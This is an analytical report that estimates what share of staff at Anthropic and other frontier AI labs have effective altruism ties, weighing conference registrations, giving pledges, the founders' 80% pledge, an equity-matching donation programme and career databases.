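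The community's small size limits how many active effective altruists a big lab can employ. If they made up half of a company with 5,000 staff, that would be 2,500 people, a quarter of even a community of 10,000, which is hard to believe. A share of 10% would be 500 people, about as many as worked at all EA-aligned organisations combined in 2019. That is a lot, but not absurd given how strongly the movement's career advice now points towards AI. The limit doesn't apply to weaker ties, because someone who took a grant years ago and never returned isn't among the 6,500.

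### The February 2026 registrations

The only published count of current lab staff taking part in the EA community covers registrations for one conference. In March 2026 Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco the month before. Transformer doesn't explain how it got the number. The date and city match EA Global: San Francisco, held from 13 to 15 February.

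People had to apply to EA Global by 1 February and wait for a decision. CEA says the bar for admission is roughly that someone is starting to act substantially on EA principles, but it cautions that attending doesn't by itself show commitment. Registering therefore suggests more interest than subscribing to a newsletter, though some people who registered may not have attended.

The 30 registrations were 1.0% of Anthropic's staff if it had 3,000 employees at the time, or 1.5% if it had 2,000. These would be the shares with EA ties only if every connected employee had registered, which is extremely unlikely. The estimate depends on the detection rate, which here is the percentage of connected staff who register for a given event. For now, the table treats every registrant as having a tie.

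| Connected staff who register | Implied number connected | Share of 3,000 staff | Share of 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 300 | 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 150 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 100 | 3.3% | 5% |

The uncertainty about headcount changes the answer by half, while the uncertainty about registration changes it sixfold.

Attendance figures suggest which rows are realistic. EA Global's London conference in June 2025, its largest up to then, drew 1,596 people, about a quarter of the 6,500 active effective altruists estimated in 2019. CEA counted 2,943 different people at its EA Global events that year. The 1,347 who didn't go to London went to the Bay Area or New York, an average of at least 670 per event, or about 10% of the 6,500. Attendance rates of 10% to 30% therefore look reasonable for people active in the movement, and imply that between 3% and 15% of Anthropic's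 staff were active in it.

The attendance rate of Anthropic staff with effective altruism connections could fall outside that range. Many of them live near the venue, which should make them more likely to attend than effective altruists in Nairobi or Sydney. But people often go to these conferences to find work or meet others in their field, and Anthropic researchers already have jobs and meet such people every day, so they may have less reason to go.

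The registration rate also depends on which kind of tie is counted. Someone who identifies as an effective altruist is much more likely to register than someone whose only tie is an old research grant. If 30 people from a staff of 3,000 registered, a 30% registration rate among self-identified effective altruists would imply that the company had 100 of them, or 3.3% of staff. A 10% rate among everyone with a documented tie would imply 300 such people, or 10% of staff, from the same 30 registrations.

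### Recruiters and neighbours

Leaving out the three recruiters reduces the count from 30 to 27. Assuming a 10% registration rate, the implied share falls from 10–15% to 9–13.5%. The correction is small, but other people were probably there for work too. A research manager who was hiring, or an engineer invited to speak, would be counted as an ordinary employee.

Because the observed share is so low, even a few registrants with no prior connection to effective altruism can change the estimate substantially. Suppose Anthropic had 3,000 staff and 30 registered, including 10% of those with a connection. The estimated share of connected staff would be 10% if nobody else registered, but 5.3% if 0.5% of unconnected staff did too. In the second case, around 14 of the 30 registrants would have had no connection before they signed up.

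Removing all the recruiters may also be a mistake, since some of them could be effective altruists. Their presence is weak evidence that some of their colleagues have effective altruism connections too, because a company is more likely to send recruiters to a conference if it has found good people there before.

The location has a similar effect. Anthropic's headquarters are in San Francisco, so a mildly curious employee could attend without booking a flight or a hotel. This makes it easier for both connected and unconnected staff to go, which raises the detection rate and the false-positive rate respectively. For both reasons, the 30 registrations correspond to a smaller true share of connected staff than they would if the conference had been in Chicago, for example.

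Attendance at a single event also depends a good deal on chance. With an expected count of 30, chance alone could easily produce 20 or 40, and a product launch that week could keep a whole team at the office. EA Global planned three conferences for 2026, with London following in May and the US East Coast in the autumn, and a single application covered all three. A count of Anthropic employees who registered for at least one of them would include more of those with ties and be less affected by one busy week. No such count seems to be public.

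Transformer also did not say how many of the 30 registrants worked on safety or policy. If 20 did, and those teams had 300 people, 6.7% of safety and policy staff would have registered, compared with 0.4% of the other 2,700. If only five did, the figures would be 1.7% and 0.9%. The total is the same in both cases, but registrants are much more concentrated in the teams that make safety decisions in the first.

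### What the comparison between labs is worth

Anthropic had more than twice as many registrations as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's unit for frontier AI, combined. Since Anthropic had nearly 30, the other four had at most 14 together. Transformer didn't give separate figures for those four, so all of their registrations could have come from OpenAI, with none from Meta or xAI.

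The difference is larger per employee, because the other four labs have many more staff between them. If they had 12,000, their 14 registrations would equal about 0.12% of staff, compared with at least 1.0% at Anthropic, a rate more than eight times as high. If they had only 6,000, Anthropic's rate would still be more than four times as high.

Part of that gap comes from geography. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its staff could wait for the May conference there. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco, as Anthropic is, so its employees had no farther to travel. After the boardroom fight of 2023, some OpenAI employees might well have preferred not to appear on the guest list of an EA conference, whereas Anthropic employees could go with a group of colleagues.

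Those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. With 12,000 staff at the other four labs, connected employees at Anthropic would need to be more than eight times as likely to register as connected employees elsewhere. If 30% of Anthropic's connected employees registered, for example, fewer than 4% of those at the other labs could have done so. A threefold difference is much more plausible, and it would still leave Anthropic's connected share nearly three times as high as that of the other four labs combined. The registrations are therefore weaker evidence for the size of any lab's share than for Anthropic having a larger share than the other four combined.

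## Public giving pledges by founders and staff

The 10% Pledge costs signers far more than attending a weekend conference, and Giving What We Can publishes most of their names. Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company.

### What signers of the 10% Pledge promise

Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* commits signers to give at least 10% of what they earn, for life or until they retire, to the organisations that can use it most effectively to improve other people's lives. Signers choose the organisations themselves. They can also pledge a percentage of their wealth, in which case they owe whichever amount is larger each year. A founder with an ordinary salary and billions in unsold shares would owe far more under this option.

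The Giving What We Can pledge isn't legally binding, so a member who wants to leave only has to fill in a form. The organization surveys members about their donations once a year, but they don't have to report what they give, so someone who stopped giving years ago could still be on the list.

Until late 2014, the Giving What We Can pledge covered only global poverty, and Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell signed that version. Amodei is member 43 and Askell is member 67. According to Giving What We Can's *Our History*, the group launched in November 2009 and had 64 members within a year. If the numbers follow the order of joining, Amodei signed by about November 2010 and Askell probably not long after. Their signatures show that both accepted one of effective altruism's central ideas before the movement had a name, but not what they later thought of the movement.

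### The signers at Anthropic

On the EA Forum, akash listed Amodei as the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, Tom Brown as the 1,214th and Jack Clark as the 4,002nd, but put "(a?)" in front of the last two names. The doubt was reasonable because Anthropic's co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark share their names with many people at other organisations, and the public list displays only names, as Giving What We Can's *Why are the names of pledged members made public?* explains.

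Later reporting has mostly resolved the question. Transformer named Clark as a signer in March 2026. In November, Madata.GR's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* (2026), a Greek article that draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, named both Clark and Brown. The evidence for Brown is thinner because Transformer didn't mention him. Neither article gives either man's member number, so entries 1,214 and 4,002 could still belong to namesakes.

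Madata.GR also reports that at least 50 current and former employees, investors and senior executives of Anthropic have signed, among them Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff. If all 50 were current staff, they would be 0.9% of the 5,300 employees that Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The known share of current staff is presumably lower, because some of the 50 have left and others only invested. However, the count is a minimum, so there may be more signers.

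Three of Anthropic's founders have signed a giving pledge, but fewer than one in a hundred of its staff are known to have done so. The Greek article, which credits the Journal, describes Amodei as typical of Anthropic. That is nearly right for the founders but badly wrong for the workforce.

Eight months earlier, Transformer had guessed that there were "dozens, if not hundreds" of other signers, apparently inferring this from the company's history. If the chief executive, another founder and a prominent early employee had all signed, and many of their first colleagues came from EA, then some of those colleagues had probably signed too. This reasoning supports "dozens", and the later count of 50 fits it. "Hundreds" is much harder to support. Giving What We Can has a little over 10,000 members worldwide, so 200 at Anthropic would be about 2% of the membership. Given its history, Anthropic could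 conceivably employ that many, but the count of 50 is not evidence that it does.

Neither article gives figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Many effective altruists have reportedly gone to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a list of 10,000 people probably includes some staff from at least one of them. But without counts for those labs, it isn't possible to tell whether Anthropic's staff sign more often.

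### What a real match would require

To count a lab's pledgers properly, an outsider would first have to assemble a dated list of its staff from LinkedIn and similar sources, then look for those names on the pledge list, allowing for nicknames and changes of surname. Each match would need a second fact to confirm it. For example, some EA Forum users put an orange diamond, the pledge's symbol, beside their names, so a profile that has the diamond and names the lab as an employer would be good confirmation. Giving What We Can could make this count more easily by asking members about their employers in its annual survey.

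Skipping the confirmation step could make the count badly wrong. The 10,000 members and 5,300 employees make 53 million possible pairs. If, for illustration, one pair in a million were different people with the same full name, the comparison would produce about 53 false matches, equal to about 1% of employees and roughly as many as all the signers in the published count. At one pair in ten million, there would be about five. In practice, the risk depends heavily on how common the name is, so a match for Tom Brown is weak evidence, while a match for Avital Balwit is nearly conclusive.

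Even a perfect match between staff names and pledge signers would include some people who are not effective altruists, such as people who stopped giving but never resigned from the pledge and signers who, like Amodei, don't identify with the movement. The pledge's wording doesn't require signers to agree with EA about which causes matter, so someone raised to tithe could sign it comfortably.

The list also omits some effective altruists. Some would rather not make a public promise, and others may feel they have already given enough by taking a lower salary to work on safety. An employee who has promised shares under Anthropic's matching scheme may see no need for a second pledge. People can also join anonymously or under a pseudonym, and Giving What We Can acknowledges that its public list omits some members.

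These omissions could easily outweigh the false matches. If 50 current Anthropic employees had signed, and a fifth of EA-connected staff take the pledge, then 250 employees, or 4.7%, would be EA-connected. If only a tenth take it, 500 would be, or 9.4%.

### The founders' 80% pledge

The seven founders who promised to give away 80% are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Brown, Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Transformer also calls Ben Mann a co-founder, but he is not one of the seven.

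Anthropic's founders mentioned in passing, in a published conversation, that they had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. EA Forum users were discussing the conversation by March 2025. The pledge reached a much wider audience through Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which he shared on 26 January 2026, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then repeated the pledge in its flotation filing, which became public on 26 October.

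Amodei's essay describes the promise as 80% of the founders' wealth, while the filing specifies 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic. The difference hardly matters at present. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, cites Forbes estimates that put Clark's net worth at $23.3 billion, of which $23.1 billion was his Anthropic stake.

The pledge's value has depended on the company's valuation:

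| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion per founder | $21 billion |
| March | Company valuation of $380 billion | $38 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | $79 billion |
| 18 November | Flotation price of $83 a share | $112 billion |
| 23 November | Closing price of $87.64 a share | $118 billion |

The $112 billion figure comes from Pollard's Associated Press story. It is more than five times the January figure, although the founders promised the same percentage throughout. Whatever its size, the sum comes from seven people, about 0.1% of the company's staff.

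The founders can also change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give directly to charities, or put the shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which they would recommend grants later).

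### Whether the 80% pledge shows an EA tie

The case for treating the 80% pledge as a sign of effective altruism rests mostly on what else is known about the founders. Three of the seven have also signed the 10% Pledge. Kaplan has recalled sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing how to investigate which charitable causes "could do the most good", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. Shultz, citing the New York Times, adds that other co-founders showed a strong interest in the movement when they lived together in San Francisco. People with that background would be expected to make a pledge like this.

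But rich people with no connection to EA make similar promises. The best-known example is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched to persuade the very rich to give most of their wealth to charity, and which doesn't require signers to support any particular cause. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Larry Ellison among the signers. Sam Altman and his husband have also signed, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Husband Among New Giving Pledge Signers*. Counting a promise to give away most of a fortune as an EA tie would therefore make the heads of Meta, xAI and OpenAI all EA-connected.

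Amodei's stated reason for the pledge isn't specific to EA either. In his essay he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem. Effective altruists usually justify giving by how much good a donation can do for the recipient. Amodei's argument would appeal equally to someone who had never heard of the movement and thought billionaires had too much money.

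The recipients will be much better evidence of EA ties than the percentage pledged. Large gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities would suggest a connection to EA, although people outside the movement use GiveWell's research too. Pollard reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. This is an early sign in the other direction, because EA charities generally look for causes where money goes further, such as malaria prevention in poor countries. One donation is little evidence about the other founders or the rest of that founder's giving, but it does show that the 80% need not all go to EA causes.

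For now, the 80% pledge on its own is poor evidence of an EA tie. Counting it would classify all seven founders as EA-connected, compared with three using the 10% Pledge.

### Whether the founders will follow through

Whether the founders keep their promise is a separate question from whether they have EA ties. A founder could keep it by giving 80% to American universities, which would not show any connection to EA. A founder who signed the 10% Pledge but gave nothing would still have a documented tie, though breaking a pledge would be a reason to doubt that the founder still held the beliefs behind it.

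One sceptic on the EA Forum argued that people rarely keep such promises, and proposed an even-odds bet that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. The record of other rich donors supports some caution. Fore reports that critics of the Giving Pledge similarly noted that most of its signers had not yet followed through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of EA, warned Transformer about "value drift", in which people gradually abandon their commitments, and said it had already happened to leading figures in the movement.

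Others expect the founders to give. Another forum user pointed out that Amodei's $10,000 donation to GiveWell, described in his 2010 blog post, was probably well over a tenth of a graduate student's income. The user also thought other founders might give a lot even if Amodei didn't. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of EA, told Transformer that he mostly trusted Anthropic's employees to honour their pledges. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, thought they would eventually, but noted that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy.

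Anthropic's founders also have less reason than most to keep their shares, which many founders do for fear of losing control of their companies. Sataua explains that each of them could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the founders' controlling share is voted.

The sceptic was more optimistic about ordinary employees. The sceptic knew many of them, believed those who said they would donate large sums, and noted that some had already started. The sceptic therefore preferred to estimate future giving from employees' actual donations rather than from the founders' intentions.

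The proposed bet would be a poor test of the founders' sincerity. According to Canelakes, they face restrictions on selling their shares for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, with a portion eligible for release after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027. That is about two weeks before the bet's deadline.

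## Participation in Anthropic's equity donation programme

Anthropic's other employees can also pledge shares to charity, and the company adds shares of its own to each pledge. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part in this equity donation programme. Known signers of the 10% Pledge make up at most 0.9% of staff. Taking part in the programme does not show that an employee is an effective altruist, because people can join to give to a church, a hospital or their old university, and the terms are generous enough to attract many such donors.

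### How the matching works

Employees who join the programme decide how much of their equity grant (the shares they receive as part of their pay) to pledge. The pledged shares go to a charity or a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic then adds shares of its own. The money must go to registered charities, so it cannot fund political campaigns.

The size of the match depends on when the employee joined. Anthropic's job advertisements in 2022 offered three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of the equity grant. People who joined from 2025 onwards get one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of the grant. According to *akrolsmir's shortform*, early employees keep the older terms. EA Forum users say the co-founders don't get the match.

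| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined in 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares added for each one pledged | 3 | 1 |
| Most that an employee can pledge with a match | Half of the grant | A quarter of the grant |
| What $1 million of pledged stock becomes | $4 million | $2 million |
| Most that charities can get from a $4 million grant | $8 million | $2 million |

The newer terms are much less generous, as the last row shows. An early employee with a $4 million grant can pledge $2 million and have the company add $6 million. A recent hire with the same grant can pledge $1 million and have the company add $1 million.

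Ivan Vendrov remembered a recruiter suggesting two-thirds in 2022, which is more than the advertised limit of half. He may have misremembered the fraction, or the recruiter may have been asking for more than the company would match.

US tax law makes the offer even better. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that people who donate shares that have risen in value can deduct the full market price from their taxable income and avoid the tax they would owe on the gain if they sold. For example, an employee might have $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing and, using simplified rates, face 30% tax on the gain and 35% on her other income. If she sells, she keeps $700,000. If she donates, she saves $350,000 in income tax, provided she earns enough to use the whole deduction. Donating therefore costs her $350,000 compared with selling. Charities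 receive $4 million on the older terms, or more than $11 for each dollar she gives up, and $2 million on the newer terms, or almost $6 per dollar.

It is less clear whether employees can still back out. One forum user thought the pledges were binding because the shares had already gone into donor-advised funds, but wasn't confident. Another estimated that about 99% of the stock had been promised to the funds but not yet transferred. Employees may be able to withdraw a promise, although a completed gift to a donor-advised fund is irrevocable.

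### What "about half" refers to

Canelakes gives the participation rate and the matching terms in one sentence, which ends with a citation to plan documents filed with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's flotation prospectus. Plan documents normally set out a scheme's rules, not how many people have joined it, so the rate may come from another part of the filing.

Her wording also leaves open whether "staff" means all employees or only eligible ones. Half of all 5,300 employees would be 2,650 people. If only 4,000 were eligible, for example because recent hires had to wait, half would be 2,000, or 38% of the workforce. The phrase "take part" also covers both someone who pledged half of their grant and someone who pledged a token amount.

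The number of participants can't be inferred from the cost to the company either. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a non-cash expense in the financials Anthropic shared with prospective investors. Matching donations in stock uses no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. The cost of the match depends on how much stock employees pledge and on what terms. If 100 early employees pledged $50 million each and were matched three to one, the match would cost $15 billion, the same as if 3,000 recent hires pledged $5 million each and were matched one to one.

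### Why participation is not a count of effective altruists

There are too few active effective altruists in the world to make up half of Anthropic's staff, so many participants in the programme must have weaker ties to EA or none.

Participation in the programme gives little idea of how many staff have EA connections, because nobody has published the share of EA-connected staff who join or the share of other staff who join. The table applies two pairs of guesses for these shares to a workforce of 5,300.

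| | If 10% of staff are EA-connected | If 40% of staff are EA-connected |
|---|---|---|
| EA-connected staff who join | 477 of 530 (90%) | 1,908 of 2,120 (90%) |
| Other staff who join | 2,147 of 4,770 (45%) | 731 of 3,180 (23%) |
| All participants | 2,624 (49.5%) | 2,639 (49.8%) |
| EA-connected share of participants | 18% | 72% |

Canelakes could have written "about half" in either case, although the EA-connected share of staff is four times as high in the second. The share could even be zero if half of the unconnected staff join, and it would have to be at least half if none of them do.

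A false-positive rate of 45% is quite believable for participation in the programme, though it would be absurd for most other signs of an EA connection. The match and the tax relief are worth the same to someone who supports a local food bank as to someone who supports malaria prevention. New hires also hear about donating shares from recruiters and colleagues, whatever their views on charity. One employee who pledged half of their equity recalled that the decision had felt pretty easy.

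The pledge is also easier to make than it looks from outside. Someone who joined in 2022 was pledging part of a stake in a start-up that might have failed, and had never held the money as cash. Giving away a few million dollars after owning them for years would be a much harder test of commitment to EA or any other cause.

Participation rates by year of hire would help a little. If 80% of staff hired in 2022 had joined the programme and only 40% of those hired in 2026, one explanation would be that the company used to hire more effective altruists. But the company also cut the match from three shares to one in 2025, which alone would have put some people off. Comparing 2022 hires with 2024 hires would avoid this problem because both groups had the older terms, although the 2022 hires would still have had two more years to sign up.

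Comparisons with other labs are difficult for the same reason, because participation may differ when the offers differ. Staff at any lab can get the tax relief if their shares have risen in value. Alphabet and Meta are already listed, so employees of Google DeepMind and Meta don't have to wait for their company to go public before they give shares away. OpenAI's employees have also been able to sell shares, including $6.6 billion worth in a single sale, and UCLA Law notes that OpenAI's founders, like Anthropic's, have pledged large amounts of stock. To compare the labs' staff, one would need to know how many people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI donate shares and what their employers add. Without both facts, one can't conclude from Anthropic's 50% that its staff are unusually generous, let alone unusually likely to be effective altruists.

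### The value of the pledges

The value of the pledged stock may better indicate who pledged it. According to Canelakes, the news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares. At the closing price on 23 November, those amounts were about $21 billion and $49 billion.

These figures are part of a widely reported total of $156 billion in charitable commitments, which excludes the founders' 80% pledge. More than half of the total is stock that the company has put into its own Public Benefit Fund, and only the $23 billion comes from employees' own equity.

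The match is about 2.3 times as large as the pledges, which falls between the older terms (3) and the newer ones (1). If *x* is the share of pledged value on the older terms, then

3x + (1 − x) = 53 / 23

so *x* is about 0.65. In dollars, employees on the older terms would have pledged $15 billion and drawn $45 billion, and those on the newer terms would have pledged $8 billion and drawn $8 billion. Because TechCrunch's figures are rounded, anything from 62% to 69% would fit.

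The 65% is a real finding only if TechCrunch knew how much stock employees had pledged under each set of terms. If it assumed a mixture of old and new terms to estimate the match, the calculation just reproduces that assumption. Canelakes gives the results but not the method, so it is unclear which TechCrunch did.

Even if the 65% figure were reliable, it would measure the share of money pledged, not the share of people. Suppose the early employees had pledged an average of $20 million each and the later ones $4 million. The $15 billion would then come from 750 people and the $8 billion from 2,000. Of these 2,750 participants, who would make up close to half of the workforce, only 27% would be on the older terms.

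According to Nolan, many of Anthropic's first staff came from EA. If early employees account for most of the pledged value, EA-connected staff probably account for a larger share of the money than of the participants. But early employees would have supplied most of the money even if none of them had heard of EA, because their shares have risen the most and they can pledge twice as large a fraction of them.

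EA Forum users have disagreed about whether the richest employees are the most altruistic. One expected smaller donations because senior employees, who he guessed were more selfish than average, own much of the stock. Another guessed the opposite, reasoning that many early and senior employees have an EA-like outlook and that an extra $1 million matters less to someone who already has $50 million. The 65% figure would slightly support the second view, but settling the question would require knowing how much stock early employees chose not to pledge.

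### Guesses about how much staff will give, and to what

Before the flotation, well-informed outsiders in the EA community tried to predict what employees would donate. Their guesses were so inaccurate that they are useful mainly as a warning about such predictions.

When investors were about to value Anthropic at roughly $60 billion, akrolsmir, who was designing a donation scheme for the charitable funding platform Manifund, offered what he considered a conservative estimate:

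$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = $90 million a year

The last three numbers stand for a fifth of employees giving away a fifth of their equity over four years. One-for-one matching would raise the total to $180 million a year, and three-for-one matching would raise it to $360 million. Another user replied that a fifth of employees giving a fifth of their equity was very optimistic. About half of the staff now take part, and the company went public at 25 times that valuation. Those who signed up may not give within four years, so the second user could still be right about donations, but both users seem to have underestimated how many employees would join.

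Early in 2026 another forum user guessed that Anthropic's staff would donate between $250 million and $1 billion in total, mostly in the first few years. He reasoned that almost nobody gives away half their wealth, and recalled from an EA survey that even people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income. TechCrunch's figure of $23 billion is 23 times the top of his range. He may have been wrong to treat the pledges like ordinary donations, which people make from money they could otherwise spend and usually without a three-to-one match.

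A LessWrong writer's guess was much higher. He supposed that staff owned 24% of Anthropic and had pledged 65% of that stake, or almost 16% of the company, whereas TechCrunch's estimates of the pledges and the match add up to less than 5%. He expected staff to donate only 14% of their stock in ways that he thought would do much for AI safety, about a fifth of what he supposed they had pledged. He described all his numbers as quick guesses that nobody should defer to.

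Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics at the non-profit SecureBio, started a similar discussion in December 2025. He thought donations from Anthropic's staff could reach billions of dollars, and concluded that he should give more of his own money before they arrived. If a charity will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would increase its budget by 10% this year but by only 1% next year. Kaufman assumed that Anthropic had many effective altruists among its early employees, but didn't estimate how many. His conclusion would hold even if only a few dozen of them had enough stock.

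The broadest forecast is even less informative about staff, because it covers several companies and doesn't separate effective altruists from other donors. Pollard cites a blog post in which Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, roughly estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy.

Predictions about which causes will receive the money have varied less than predictions about how much will be given. Transformer expected much of the money to go to non-profits that do alignment research, evaluate models or design rules for AI, and little to groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI. Someone who replied to the LessWrong writer likewise expected most of it to fund inoffensive safety research of the kind AI companies already do, and considered such research unlikely to prevent human extinction.

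The employee who found pledging easy lends these predictions some support, writing that their donation preferences were very similar to those behind vastly larger amounts of colleagues' equity. This suggests that people with similar ideas about charity pledged much of the money. It doesn't show that most participants share those ideas, because a few hundred early employees could own most of the stock this employee had in mind.

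### What the recipients would reveal

The causes that employees eventually fund will be better evidence of their ties to EA than their participation in the programme. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities overlooked by mainstream donors are preparing for money from AI staff, because many AI researchers have ties to EA. Donations to shrimp welfare, for example, would be stronger evidence of a connection than donations to hospitals, because many people outside EA give to hospitals but very few give to shrimp welfare.

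If 20% of EA-connected participants and 1% of the others donated to charities for shrimp, fish or insects, the two scenarios with almost identical participation rates would be easy to tell apart. There would be about 117 such donors if 10% of staff were EA-connected, and about 389 if 40% were. The 20% and 1% rates are also guesses.

Donations to AI safety would be a weaker sign of EA connections, because people who build AI have their own reasons to worry about it. If 60% of EA-connected participants and 30% of the others gave to safety groups, there would be about 930 donors in the first scenario and 1,364 in the second. The second number is less than 50% higher than the first, whereas the difference for donations to shrimp welfare is more than threefold. Gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities probably fall in between.

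An analysis of these donations should count donors rather than dollars, because one early employee giving $100 million to shrimp welfare could make it look like the most popular cause at the company. It would also need to allow for the influence of advisers. Transformer notes that Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds, and that Longview Philanthropy and others offer similar services. A busy engineer who doesn't care much about EA might contribute to a Coefficient fund on a colleague's recommendation, and her money would then go to causes that Coefficient had chosen.

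Some organisations will be missing from the programme's recipients for reasons unrelated to what employees want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Political donations won't appear in the programme either. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom Transformer describes as AI safety champions. The employee who pledged half of their equity later wondered whether that had been a mistake, because political donations might do more good than matched gifts to charities.

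Little of this evidence exists yet. According to one LessWrong writer, who drew partly on private information, staff sold about $5 billion of shares for themselves in early 2026, but their donor-advised funds could sell at most $250 million. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes says the restriction ends for most shareholders 180 days after the flotation, or sooner if the company publishes its first-quarter results early enough.

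Even then, the money could sit in donor-advised funds for years, because the funds aren't required to pay out a minimum each year. Some Forum users expect employees who think AI will soon transform the world to donate quickly, while others expect employees with demanding jobs to keep putting the decision off.

Once the grants start, they will be hard to trace to Anthropic's staff. American organisations that run donor-advised funds list the charities they support in their annual tax returns, but not the donor who recommended each grant. Most returns covering 2027 will appear in 2028. The charities may be a quicker source, since many will know where their new donors work.

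## Career histories and other public records of named staff

Many of the past jobs of Anthropic's employees are public. An outsider could list a lab's staff, look up where each person used to work and who funded them, and count those who have had a job, grant or fellowship from an EA organisation. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for any of the five labs, whether from LinkedIn profiles, staff pages or the author lists of papers. Several people have compiled lists that would help, though for other purposes.

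### Databases of people and jobs

The most useful list is AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began developing in October 2017 to track people and organisations in AI safety. Contributors enter each position by hand after checking archived team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and similar sources. A sister site, Org Watch, uses the same database and covers employers outside AI safety. A copy of the database on uithub, a site for reading code, has fields for each person's employer, job title, dates and sources.

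Since the database includes EA organisations such as GiveWell and 80,000 Hours as well as AI companies, a programmer could search it for people who have worked at both. However, the search wouldn't show what share of a lab's staff they make up. Rice writes that he has no firm criteria for whom to include. At companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), he tries to add only the safety staff, but he adds everyone if he can't tell who works on safety. The database might therefore list only the safety team at one lab and a mixture of teams at another.

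Rice also notices people whose names come up often on LessWrong and Facebook, which probably makes him more likely to find safety researchers who belong to the EA community. Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 20 have EA ties, and the database lists 16 of those 20 but only 40 of the other 80. The share with EA ties in the database would be 16 out of 56, or 29%, instead of 20%. The database also lacks many interns, former employees, and start and end dates. Without an end date, it is hard to tell whether someone still works at a lab.

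Other lists cover job changes. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, has a table of 105 career moves by 80 people, which its editors compiled partly by machine. A table of moves leaves out anyone who has only had one employer. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) is narrower, with 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It excludes xAI and anyone who joined from outside those five companies, so it would not include a move from an EA charity to Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses the founding of xAI, but its subject is how today's leading AI models came about, not who had ties to EA.

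The Information's chart of 64 people with power at Anthropic is a convenient but imperfect sample of the leadership, because ten of them don't work there. Five are outside directors and five are members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees include Zach Robinson, who has run two EA organisations, so counting them would raise the share with EA ties without adding any employees. The other 54 were at most 1.8% of the roughly 3,000 people Anthropic then employed. The chart leaves out junior staff, who presumably do most of the company's safety research.

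Research papers would add some of those junior staff. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on AI safety papers from dozens of organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. The names on such papers are a reasonable first draft of a list of safety researchers. Someone would still have to remove outside co-authors and add policy staff, who may never write a technical paper.

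Old documents can also establish ties that a current staff page omits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, includes a list of workshop participants and their employers. It lists Amanda Askell as a member of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark under OpenAI. Askell's listing is good evidence of a past tie, whether or not she now calls herself an effective altruist.

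### Moves between labs

Investors and recruiters have far larger databases than any volunteer could build. The venture capital firm SignalFire tracks more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organisations. Its report (SignalFire, 2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

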